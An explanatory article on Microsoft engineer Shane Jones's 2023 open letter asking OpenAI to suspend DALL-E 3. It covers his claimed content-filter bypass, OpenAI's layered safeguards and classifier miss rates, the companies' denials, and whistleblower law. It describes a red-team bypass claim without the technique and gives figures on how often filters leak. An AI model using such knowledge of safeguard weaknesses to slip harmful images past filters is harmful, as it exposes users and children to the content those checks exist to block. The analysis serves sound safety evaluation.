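# Shane Jones's December 2023 open letter to OpenAI's board about DALL-E 3

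## What did the letter ask OpenAI's board to do, and why?

On 14 December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, the company's text-to-image model. Jones wrote that users could bypass some of the model's content filters and that the model was dangerous even when they didn't. Jones deleted the letter the same day because Microsoft's legal department demanded it. The press covered the letter nearly seven weeks later, when Jones sent the text to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general.

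Jones was a principal software engineering lead whose job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to O'Brien's March 2024 Associated Press report, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Jones tested DALL-E 3 without being assigned to, and described the work as independent research and personal red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

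DALL-E 3 generates new pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. OpenAI trained it on captioned images, some publicly available and some licensed, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI released the model to ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise customers in October 2023, and also offered it to outside developers through an API, which lets other software use the model. Microsoft offered it free in Bing Chat and Bing Image Creator, as announced in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, and also used it in Microsoft Designer. By March 2024, Bing Image Creator had become Copilot Designer, the name Jones used in later complaints.

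The board that Jones addressed was about two weeks old. In November 2023 OpenAI's previous board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after a struggle for control of the company. On 29 November Altman and the new chair, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, announced the new board to staff. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed on from the old board. Microsoft, which Fortune (2023) described as OpenAI's largest investor, became a non-voting observer. The three directors had already promised to recruit more members and strengthen the company's governance, and on 8 December Taylor reported that two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale would review the events around Altman's dismissal.

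### The demands and the two arguments

The full text of the open letter survives because Jones reprinted it in the attachments to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a 6 March letter to a committee of Microsoft's board. The open letter has five short paragraphs, which follow a disclaimer that the opinions were Jones's and not Microsoft's.

Jones asked OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately, both in its own products and through the API. Jones then wanted the company to review the model's entire development and deployment, starting by finding and removing harmful content in the training data. DALL-E 3 was to stay off the market until OpenAI had finished the review and retrained the model, which Jones thought would probably be necessary. Jones did not specify a test that the retrained model would have to pass. The letter made no separate request about Microsoft's image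 tools, but Jones urged Microsoft to take Copilot Designer out of public use in an internal post on 14 February 2024.

One argument for all this concerns a bypass. Two weeks earlier, Jones wrote, a weakness had turned up in OpenAI's deployment of DALL-E 3 that let users past some of the content filters to make disturbing, violent images. Jones had reported it to Microsoft and to OpenAI, and that morning it was still open. GeekWire later got the dates from Jones: a report inside Microsoft on 1 December, and a submission through OpenAI's website on 9 December. So OpenAI had had the details for five days. (Both companies have since denied that the method got past their safeguards.)

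Jones's other argument was that DALL-E 3 posed a serious public safety risk simply because it could make "reprehensible images that reflect the worst of humanity". He argued that adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough, particularly when nobody had tested the filters rigorously and they relied on AI to monitor AI.

Most of what Jones wanted depends on the capability argument. That argument is about what the model learned in training, which repairing a filter doesn't change, so it would hold even if Jones were wrong about the bypass. A bypass, if real, is a reason to repair the filter, and perhaps to switch the model off while engineers do so, but a poor reason to clean out the training data and retrain the model.

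Jones's argument also assumes that the filters sometimes fail. If they never did, the model behind them could not harm anyone through OpenAI's products, whatever it had learned. The assumption is easy to grant, because OpenAI's own system card reported failures. Its output classifier for sexual images, a second model that inspects finished pictures, caught only 78.1 per cent of a hard 64-item test set in its best configuration.

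The complaint about testing is partly right. Before release, OpenAI brought in outside red teamers and analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial, and it published measurements on sexual imagery and pictures of public figures. It published no comparable figure for violent images, which Jones was writing about.

Jones's March 2024 comments to O'Brien fit the capability argument less well. He said the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures as Copilot Designer users because the two companies used different safeguards. If the same model yields fewer harmful pictures behind better filters, then filters prevent many of them, and the case for pulling DALL-E 3 from ChatGPT is weaker than the case for pulling it from Microsoft's product. But Jones was talking about ordinary use, and users determined to get around the filters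 are harder to stop.

### What would cleaner training data have cost?

Jones did not mention that OpenAI had already filtered the training data once. According to the system card, the company tried to remove the most explicit material before training, including graphic sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. But it also relaxed DALL-E 2's broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, relying instead on narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. Jones was in effect asking OpenAI to reverse this decision, which it had made to get more training data and to reduce a bias against generating women, whose pictures the broad filters had disproportionately removed.

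OpenAI described the drawbacks of stricter filtering in a 2022 post on DALL-E 2. The company built classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images and set them to catch nearly all such images, which also produced many false alarms. The classifiers removed roughly 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. The filtering also skewed the remaining data, making the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the captions but "man" only 6 per cent less frequent. OpenAI trained two versions of an older model, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and prompted each for pictures of a chief executive. The unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

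OpenAI could largely correct this by reweighting. It trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, then divided the first probability by the second to get the image's weight. An image with a 0.8 chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts four times as much in training. This compensates for the kinds of picture that the filter removed disproportionately. With these weights, the change in frequency for both words shrank to about 1 per cent.

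None of that looks prohibitive. The post also provides the best support for Jones's view that OpenAI would have to retrain the model. According to the post, the company preferred to filter too much because teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget. Doing the work late adds a larger burden, because cleaning the data doesn't change a model that has already been trained. OpenAI would have had to train DALL-E 3 again and keep it from customers in the meantime.

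It is less clear what OpenAI would have gained for the money. In the 2022 comparison, the filtered model generally produced less graphic content on request rather than none. Image models combine things they have learned separately, so a model trained without violent pictures could probably still make some. A filter strict enough to prevent that would presumably also remove war photography and a fair amount of historical art. Jones wanted OpenAI to start with data filtering, whereas OpenAI's later system card for the video model Sora treated it as one additional layer of defence among several.

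### Is the ability to make violent pictures a public safety risk?

Jones warned of harm to mental health, especially that of children and of people who have lived through mass shootings, domestic violence or hate crimes. Violent images can surely distress them, but Jones cited no study or case and did not explain how the images would reach them. This omission matters most for the bypass, because someone who works around a filter to make a gory picture wanted it, and nobody else sees it unless that person shares it. Jones would have had to argue that users would spread the pictures or target someone with them, and that DALL-E 3 made this much easier than the violent images already online did.

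Jones made a better argument in a March 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Jones complained that Copilot Designer sometimes added sexualised images of women to pictures when the user had asked for something innocent, while the Android app was rated "E for Everyone". Showing a child a sexualised picture in response to a harmless request is a product safety problem on almost any definition. The December letter does not include this complaint.

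Bing Image Creator could also be criticized on narrower grounds that didn't depend on an argument about public safety. Microsoft had told users in its launch announcement that it had trained its moderation system to avoid nudity, violence and hate speech. If the tool made violent pictures anyway, it fell short of what the company had promised.

OpenAI has since moved in the opposite direction from the letter. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the image generator it launched in ChatGPT in March 2025 was generally allowed to depict violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, and OpenAI aimed to block photorealistic, graphic violence only in certain contexts. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was replacing blanket refusals in sensitive areas with a more precise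 approach to preventing real-world harm. On this view, the ability to depict violence does not by itself make a model dangerous. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because it sells the product, but this limited point is sound, since newspapers and museums show violence too.

The addendum also has figures that support Jones's case. OpenAI turned thousands of red teamers' attacks on the new generator into an automatic test. With every layer of safeguards running, 2.9 per cent of the attempts still produced an image that broke the rules. Without refusals by the chat model, the figure was 4.5 per cent, but with those refusals the system also rejected 14.4 per cent of acceptable requests, up from 5.9 per cent. How much the remaining failures matter depends on what and whom the images show.

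Jones told the board very little about the vulnerability. The letter does not describe the technique, which was prudent because the post was public and Jones believed the vulnerability was still open. But it also includes no sample image or count, so a director could not tell whether the technique worked every time or once in a hundred attempts. In March 2024 Jones sent Microsoft's board a link to more than 200 images, but those came from Copilot Designer. The only kind of content the letter specifies is violence. It does not mention sexual images or real people, although Jones would later cite the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift in January 2024 as an example of the abuse behind the warning.

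### What became of the request

There is no sign that OpenAI ever suspended DALL-E 3 over the letter. When GeekWire asked at the end of January 2024, a spokesperson said the company had investigated Jones's report immediately. The spokesperson denied the bypass and listed the safeguards in place, but did not mention a suspension, a review or retraining. Microsoft was still promoting the model in October 2024, in its *Designer improvements with DALL-E-3 (Bing Image Creator)* (2024).

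OpenAI eventually retired DALL-E 3 because it was out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025, exactly 23 months after the letter, and shut off the model in the API on 12 May 2026, along with DALL-E 2. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model faster when safety requires it, but DALL-E 3 got about six months' notice, the usual minimum for a generally available model. The reason given in OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* is a "continuous upgrade process". In *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)*, a Microsoft moderator replied to Nico (2026) that the retirement date on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was 18 February 2026, with a possible six-month extension for existing customers.

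OpenAI pointed developers to its newer GPT Image models, not to a retrained DALL-E 3. It still uses filters with its image generators. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, it screens requests before generation and checks the picture afterwards. The DALL-E name lasted a little longer in ChatGPT on the DALL-E GPT, a version of the chatbot for making images. Newer models had already replaced the technology behind it, as Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* explained. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it would retire the DALL-E GPT on 30 August, and advised users to download any pictures they wanted to keep.

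## Did Jones's method get past DALL-E 3's safeguards?

The public evidence doesn't settle this. Jones wrote that the method got past some filters, while Microsoft and OpenAI each said they had investigated and found that it did not get past theirs. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because DALL-E 3 had several safeguards and a request could pass one and fail another.

### What happened to a request

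A ChatGPT user in late 2023 might have asked for a gory picture of a street fight. One safeguard against this was already built into the model. OpenAI had filtered the training data, though less strictly than for DALL-E 2. This filtering made the model worse at drawing gore, but it could probably still do so.

OpenAI's system card listed five other safeguards, which applied to each request. ChatGPT could refuse to pass the request on. A classifier checked the messages between the user and ChatGPT for breaches of the usage policy. Blocklists stopped particular words, which OpenAI chose based on its experience with DALL-E 2, its own searches for risks and early users' results. If the request passed these checks, ChatGPT rewrote it as a more detailed prompt, partly to improve the picture and partly to make the prompt follow the rules. DALL-E 3 then generated the picture, and output classifiers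 checked it before the user saw it.

OpenAI added a further step to prevent unrequested sexual images. When the output classifier detected one, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the model away from a similar result. On prompts chosen to provoke such images, the launch version of DALL-E 3 produced them 0.7 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's testers found that an innocently worded request could still produce a forbidden picture. A filter that checks only the request's text will miss such cases. An output classifier, which checks the picture itself, can catch them, but it also makes mistakes.

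### How good was the check on the finished picture?

OpenAI published detailed results for only one output classifier, the one for sexual images. That classifier combined CLIP, an existing model that converts a picture into numbers describing its content, with a small network that turns those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained the small network.

The main difficulty was labelling the training pictures. At first OpenAI labelled a picture unsafe if a text filter flagged its prompt. But unsafe prompts sometimes produced harmless pictures, so some of the labels the classifier learned from were wrong. OpenAI then rescored the pictures with a Microsoft image-recognition service, and people checked 1,024 of them to decide which score should count as sexual.

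The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was sexual. To correct this, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless and 100,000 sexual pictures, and pasted a sexual picture over a fifth of each harmless one. A classifier trained only on these might have learned to detect the pasting, so OpenAI made matching copies with a harmless picture pasted in the same place. OpenAI also had the classifier score three sections of each picture instead of only the centre, and used the highest risk score.

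| Version of the classifier | Caught among early users' sexual images | Caught among 64 hard cases | False alarms on another test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted pictures added | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
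| Three sections scored | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

On the hard cases, the first version caught 1 of 64 images and the last caught 50. The pasted pictures made no difference on the early users' images but helped a lot on the hard cases, many of which had small offensive areas.

Jones had complained that the filters relied on AI to monitor AI. That accurately describes both this classifier and how OpenAI cleaned its labels, but it is a weak objection because the automatic cleaning more than tripled detection on the hard cases and reduced false alarms.

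Even so, the final version of the classifier would miss about 61 of every 1,000 sexual images like those from early users. It would also block about 104 of every 1,000 harmless images like those in the other test set. OpenAI could make the classifier stricter to catch more sexual images, but it would then block more harmless ones too.

This is why the other layers are needed. If another check stopped half of the requests behind those 61 images, about 30 images would still reach users. That estimate assumes the two checks fail independently, but safeguards often fail together. An innocently worded request may get past ChatGPT, the text classifier and the blocklists for the same reason.

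None of this means that Jones was right. An error rate implies that some forbidden images will get past the safeguards, but not that a particular method reliably gets them through. And the figures are for sexual images, whereas Jones wrote about violent ones.

### Can both accounts be accurate?

In the open letter, as reprinted in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones claimed that his method let users "bypass some of the content filtering safeguards" in OpenAI's deployment of DALL-E 3. Microsoft told GeekWire that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its own AI image tools. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems". Neither statement included a description of the tests, the number of attempts or their results.

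Microsoft's denial doesn't contradict Jones, because it concerned Microsoft's own products and he had written about OpenAI's deployment. The same model can behave differently in two products. The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads* described an unrelated case from December 2023 in which Microsoft's filters allowed a request that OpenAI's blocked, and Microsoft declined to treat this as a security vulnerability.

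OpenAI's denial is harder to reconcile with the letter, because it covered the deployment Jones had written about. Both could still be accurate if Jones used the API and OpenAI tested in ChatGPT, since the two had different safeguards in some cases, according to the system card. Jones didn't specify in the letter which of them he used, and OpenAI didn't specify in its statement where its staff tried the method.

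The word "some" might also explain the disagreement. Suppose the method got a request past the text checks, but the output classifier then blocked the image. Jones would be right that the method bypassed some safeguards, and OpenAI would be right that its safety systems as a whole held. But Jones also wrote that the method could be used to make disturbing, violent images. If Jones had made such images, the output classifier did not block everything.

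Perhaps OpenAI did not consider those pictures forbidden. A picture can be disturbing without being graphic, and Jones's idea of a harmful image was broader than Microsoft's. In February 2024 Jones complained that Microsoft's Copilot Designer still produced pictures of young people with realistic rifles, which he had reported before. The tool evidently was not set to block them at the time.

The most plausible way for both sides to be right combines these two explanations. Jones might have found a way to get a picture from a request that OpenAI's text checks normally refused, and reasonably called that a bypass. OpenAI might have looked at the picture, found nothing that broke its rules, and concluded that its safeguards had worked. In that case, the weakness would have been real but less serious than the letter suggested.

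The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI had fixed the weakness before it tested Jones's method. GadgetBlog's *Microsoft's legal department allegedly silenced an engineer who raised concerns* reproduced a statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company received the report on 1 December and investigated immediately. That was eight days before Jones submitted his own report, but Microsoft said that one of its senior product leaders had also passed the report on. Jones wrote that the weakness was still open on 14 December. So if OpenAI did test the method immediately, the method failed in that test but still worked for Jones almost two weeks later. OpenAI could have fixed the weakness after the letter, but that wouldn't explain why the method failed in an earlier test. At the end of January, Jones was still offering to help fix it.

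### Could Jones have been mistaken?

A tester outside OpenAI gets either a picture or a refusal, with no record of which safeguards acted. DALL-E 3 also produces a different picture each time, so a forbidden image can get through by chance and make an ineffective method look effective.

The figures for the sexual-image classifier suggest how easily a forbidden picture could get through by chance. If every attempt produced a forbidden picture and the classifier caught each one with a probability of 0.939, the chance of it catching 11 in a row would be 0.939 to the 11th power, or about 0.5. Someone who tried 11 times would have an even chance of getting at least one picture past it without any special method. In practice, errors on similar pictures are not independent, and OpenAI's filter for violence may have been better or worse. Even so, to establish a bypass, Jones needed to compare the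 success rates with and without his method, and the letter contains no such comparison.

Jones's later record is still a reason to take the claim seriously. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI met Jones to discuss the concerns. OpenAI also later thanked Jones publicly for finding a different flaw, which let users generate images that the system would otherwise have refused. This doesn't confirm the December report, but it shows that Jones could find a genuine bypass, which makes a beginner's error less likely.

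OpenAI's willingness to acknowledge a flaw that Jones had found also bears on its credibility. But in January 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft were answering questions about the Taylor Swift deepfakes, and admitting that they had left a known weakness open would have been much more embarrassing. Their denials are evidence, because both companies had the details of Jones's method and could run it, but that evidence is not independent.

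### What would decide it?

The most useful document would be the report Jones submitted, with the exact steps and the product he used. An independent tester could then make perhaps a hundred attempts with the method, and as many without it, on the December 2023 version of that product. Someone other than Jones or the companies would have to judge the pictures against the rules in force at the time. Logs of which safeguards acted on each attempt would show whether the method had defeated one layer or all of them.

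There is no public evidence that anyone outside Microsoft and OpenAI tested the method. The open letter left out the technique, so its readers could not try it. Jones gave documents and other materials to staff of the US Senate's commerce committee and offered them to Microsoft's board, but neither has published a test.

An outsider probably can't test Jones's method now. OpenAI has shut off DALL-E 3 in the API, and Bing Image Creator uses Microsoft's own image model by default, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. Even while DALL-E 3 was available, a failed attempt would have proved little once OpenAI had changed the filters. The companies could still publish their test records, if they kept them.

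### Do the Copilot Designer images support the wider argument?

Jones's letter also argued more broadly that DALL-E 3 was dangerous even without a bypass, and he later had much better evidence for this. His March 2024 letters, which accompanied an archive of more than 200 Copilot Designer images, described pictures that came from ordinary requests.

Other people got similar results. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* reports that CNBC replicated Jones's results, and lists images of demons and monsters alongside abortion terms, teenagers with assault rifles, sexualised women in violent scenes, and underage drinking and drug use. Avram Piltch, an editor, ran separate tests for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* and asked several times for a picture of a Jewish boss. Almost all the results were stereotypes, and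 some were plainly antisemitic. The article is an opinion piece, but Piltch had no stake in Jones's dispute with Microsoft, and his test was simple enough for readers to repeat.

Copilot Designer did produce offensive pictures in response to harmless requests, but it is unclear how often. Jones collected the 200 bad images over about three months and didn't say how many attempts he made, so the failure rate could be high or low. The complaints also covered very different problems. Disney characters on beer cans and handguns may be a copyright problem for Microsoft, but they are not the kind of public safety risk Jones described in the December letter.

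Violence was the letter's main subject, but in an internal post on 14 February, Jones wrote that Microsoft's Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting images with widespread gun violence and blood. Jones's remaining complaint about guns concerned pictures of young people holding them. That complaint is reasonable for a product open to children, but it is narrower than the letter's warning about images reflecting the worst of humanity.

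IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024) quotes Jones as saying that the experience gave a first insight into what the training dataset probably was and how little it had been cleaned. The images of children with rifles are weak evidence for this, because a model can combine the two without training on any picture that contained both. The sexualised images fit Jones's explanation better, since nobody had asked for them and the model presumably learned the association in training.

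Jones cited OpenAI's system card as proof that the companies had known about these sexualised images before launch. They had, but the passage he quoted describes an early version of DALL-E 3 and does not include the 0.7 per cent rate that OpenAI reported for the launch version after adding its steering step. Jones said the problem persisted in Copilot Designer, and CNBC's results are consistent with this. Microsoft's version may have lacked that step or used it differently.

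Microsoft changed the filters quickly once the press reported the story. By 8 March, two days after Jones sent the letters, the tool was blocking several terms related to abortion and cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also refused requests for children with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations. But it still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson's statement to CNBC that the company was continuously monitoring and adjusting its safety filters.

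These repairs give some support to both sides. Blocking particular terms doesn't change what the model can draw, so Microsoft was removing reported examples without fixing the underlying problem, much as Jones had warned. But Microsoft did stop several kinds of harmful image within days without withdrawing the product. It could have done so at least three weeks earlier, because Jones's February post already included the abortion and rifle examples.

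The findings are also mainly about Microsoft's product. O'Brien reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024) that Jones accepted ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the same faults. When OpenAI tried 500 requests likely to produce pictures of public figures, ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent of them. Jones's concession doesn't extend to the API, whose users did not go through ChatGPT. The evidence from March 2024 therefore justified restricting Copilot Designer until Microsoft had improved its filters, and perhaps checking the API for the same faults, but not suspending DALL-E 3 everywhere.

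## Why was the letter deleted, and what protects an employee who publishes such a warning?

Jones deleted the letter because Microsoft's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs department (CELA) demanded it through a manager. Microsoft did not explain the demand in its statements to GeekWire, the Associated Press and Axios. US law in 2023 gave an employee in Jones's position little protection. The main federal proposal since then would protect an employee who writes to a senator, but probably not one who posts on LinkedIn.

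### Two weeks in December

Jones told his managers about the weakness on Friday 1 December 2023. They told him to also report it through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. GeekWire published the reply that Jones said he received the same day. The security staff wrote that they monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, that the reported problem didn't seem to affect either, and that Jones should try OpenAI's website. They then closed the case.

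The reply makes sense from a team that watches for intruders. But Microsoft used DALL-E 3 in its own products, and the reply did not direct Jones to anyone at the company responsible for faults in the model.

Jones sent the details through OpenAI's website on Saturday 9 December and says he heard nothing back. On the morning of Thursday 14 December he posted the letter and promptly told his leadership team, partly because Microsoft was an observer on OpenAI's board. His manager contacted him shortly afterwards. According to Jones's January 2024 letter, reprinted in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, the manager said he had to delete the post without waiting for the legal department's specific justification, which it would email very soon. Jones reluctantly deleted the post.

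Jones says the email never came, although he repeatedly asked for an explanation over the following month. In March he wrote that CELA still refused to communicate with him directly. All of this comes from Jones, who heard the demand secondhand from the manager. Microsoft did not dispute his account in its replies to GeekWire or the Associated Press.

### Why did CELA want the letter gone?

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had recommended that Jones use its internal channels so that it could "appropriately validate and test his concerns before escalating it publicly". It later added that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI because the flaw concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had relayed his feedback. These statements explain why Microsoft would have preferred Jones to wait, but not which rule, if any, the post broke or why he never got the promised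 email.

The point about internal channels is weak, because Jones had used them and Microsoft had referred him elsewhere. Microsoft's point about the product leader is better. If OpenAI received the report on 1 December and investigated immediately, as it told Engadget, Jones published his letter believing OpenAI had ignored his report when it had already looked into it. A short reply from either company might have prevented the dispute.

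Any explanation for CELA's demand is therefore a guess. The post announced an unfixed weakness in a partner's product, which could have encouraged people to look for it. In the post, a Microsoft engineering lead also called for the withdrawal of a model that Microsoft used in its own products, about two weeks after the company gained its observer seat. Jones suspected that Microsoft wanted to avoid bad press. A concern about trade secrets seems less likely, since the letter contained no technical detail.

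### Did Jones publish too soon?

Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. Jones gave OpenAI five days, including a weekend. Even counting from 1 December, OpenAI had the report for only 13 days.

But those deadlines mainly govern the release of technical details, which Jones withheld. Readers of the letter learned that some of the filters could be bypassed to produce violent images, which wouldn't have helped them much to do it themselves. Since 2025, Project Zero has named the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, while withholding the details. Jones published his letter slightly sooner after his report than that and revealed a little more.

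Waiting 90 days for a better filter also wouldn't have addressed all of Jones's concerns, because he thought the model was dangerous even without the bypass. He could still have emailed the directors privately and given them a week or two to respond. His letters don't mention trying this. Publishing so soon was hasty, but it probably did little harm.

### Did Microsoft interfere with OpenAI's board?

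Jones made a more serious accusation in his 6 March 2024 letter to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board. He asked for an independent investigation into whether CELA had interfered with OpenAI's directors and their duty to pursue the organisation's mission.

Jones began his argument with OpenAI's charter, which says the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning an obligation to put humanity's interests first. In the charter, OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Microsoft was a stakeholder with commercial goals. Jones found it significantly concerning that Microsoft's lawyers had stopped an employee from personally warning a nonprofit board with such a charter.

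This argument would be strong if the deletion had kept the letter from the directors, but Jones wrote in March that he still didn't know whether Microsoft had delivered it to them. The demand he described applied to the post, and he didn't report any ban on emailing the same text to the directors. A LinkedIn post was also an unreliable way to reach them. Still, an employee whose legal department has just demanded that he remove a letter could reasonably fear the consequences of sending it again.

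Microsoft was in an awkward position because it had the letter taken down when it was also one of the recipients, as an observer on OpenAI's board. An observer doesn't ordinarily owe a company the duties that a director does, and Microsoft was probably not obliged to pass the letter on. OpenAI's charter didn't bind Microsoft either. OpenAI was responsible for managing the conflict of interest that came with giving its largest investor an observer seat on its board.

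Deleting the letter probably didn't affect whether OpenAI suspended DALL-E 3. The directors could easily have read the letter once the press reported it, and OpenAI still doesn't seem to have suspended the model. At most, the deletion seems to have delayed the warning by nearly seven weeks.

Jones's evidence supports a narrower complaint, that Microsoft sold products that used DALL-E 3 while its lawyers decided whether an employee's public criticism of the model stayed online. The lawyers may have had good reasons, but they should have told Jones what they were. Microsoft's board was a sensible place to raise this because, unlike Jones, it could ask CELA for the reasons.

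### Were Microsoft's internal channels any good?

In the same letter, Jones asked the committee to review how Microsoft handled reports of AI problems. The company's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email alias that forwarded them to five employees. Senders got no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a response. He wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office didn't forward reports about the product to the team that ran it. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's system for cybersecurity threats, which he considered robust.

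Microsoft called its reporting channels robust as well. According to Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws*, it also said it had dedicated red teams and that Jones was not associated with any of them. That doesn't answer his complaint, though it might be a reason to check his findings carefully. A company needs a way to handle reports from employees outside its red teams, because those teams won't find everything.

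Jones was not a neutral judge of the system, but the reply from Report It Now supports him. In it, a security team closed his report about an AI model because it didn't concern Microsoft's network or accounts. The report did reach OpenAI through the product leader, but Jones had no tracking system where he could have seen this.

Jones was able to criticise Microsoft's products internally. His 14 February post calling for Copilot Designer to be withdrawn received more than 70,000 views on an internal channel for communicating with senior leaders. He also presented his case to senior managers responsible for the tool, who kept it available.

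### The approaches to officials

On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to Washington State's senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, to Representative Adam Smith and to Bob Ferguson, the state's attorney general. He asked them to look into the risks of AI image generators and how companies governed them. He also wanted the government to create a system for reporting and tracking AI risks, and to reassure employees that they could raise concerns without retaliation. In February he met staff from the Senate Commerce Committee.

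Jones's request to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 6 March was milder than the December letter. He had already urged Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer and, when it refused, to add warnings and raise the Android app's age rating. He asked the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, about the risks, and did not request a fine or a ban. The agency confirmed to O'Brien that it had received the letter but declined further comment.

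Axios wrote at the time that whistleblowing had produced headlines and hearings but no substantial changes in the tech industry. Microsoft did tighten Copilot Designer's filters within two days of Jones's March letters. By then CNBC had reported the story, so it's hard to tell how much the letters to officials contributed.

### What protected Jones in 2023?

Jones told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if necessary, but he would have had few options. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it did not stop a private employer from telling him to delete a post. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal research group. Congress has instead passed whistleblower protections for particular industries and subjects, including railway and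 food safety, but not AI.

Microsoft is publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected its employees if they reported suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or the government. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) describes a related complaint that OpenAI employees made under securities law in 2024, arguing that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Jones might have argued that Microsoft misled its shareholders about the safety of its image tools. But his December letter concerned OpenAI's product and did not allege fraud.

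State law offered a little more protection. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss workers for almost any reason, but 44 states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. Wilson and colleagues write that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific violation of a statute, which Jones did not do.

Washington's Supreme Court took a broader view of public policy in *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996). The company had fired an armoured-truck driver for leaving his truck, against company rules, to help a woman being threatened with a knife. The court held that the firing violated the public policy of saving human life. Jones could have cited the case, but he was warning about harm to mental health, a much less immediate danger than a knife attack. The exception also concerns dismissals, and Jones still had his job in March 2024, so it would have mattered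 only if he had refused to delete the letter and Microsoft had fired him.

### Would newer laws cover the letter?

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, would not have protected Jones. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law protects safety disclosures only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Violent pictures fall far short of that threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed eligibility. The final law covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, but Jones had tested DALL-E 3 on his own initiative, and he lived in Washington State.

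The federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would let employees report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that either had happened.

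The bill also covers an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. Jones's way past an image filter would not count as one. He would instead have to show that he reasonably believed the images posed a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe under the same wording in the law for federal employees. The December letter would still be a difficult case, because Jones named vulnerable groups but gave no evidence of how the images would harm them.

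His FTC letter, which accused Microsoft of marketing Copilot Designer as safe for everyone while knowing that it produced harmful images, would have a better chance of protection. Federal law prohibits deceptive marketing, so Jones could say he had reported a suspected violation. The bill's exclusion for common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, would fit Copilot Designer poorly because the tool's main purpose is to generate images with AI, though Microsoft might still invoke it.

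Who receives the warning matters as much as what it says. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to people at the employer who supervise the employee or could act on the problem. Applied to Jones's warnings, and assuming that their content qualified, it would give these results:

| Date | Warning | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Reports to managers and Report It Now | Yes |
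| 9 December 2023 | Report through OpenAI's website | Probably not |
| 14 December 2023 | Open letter on LinkedIn | Probably not |
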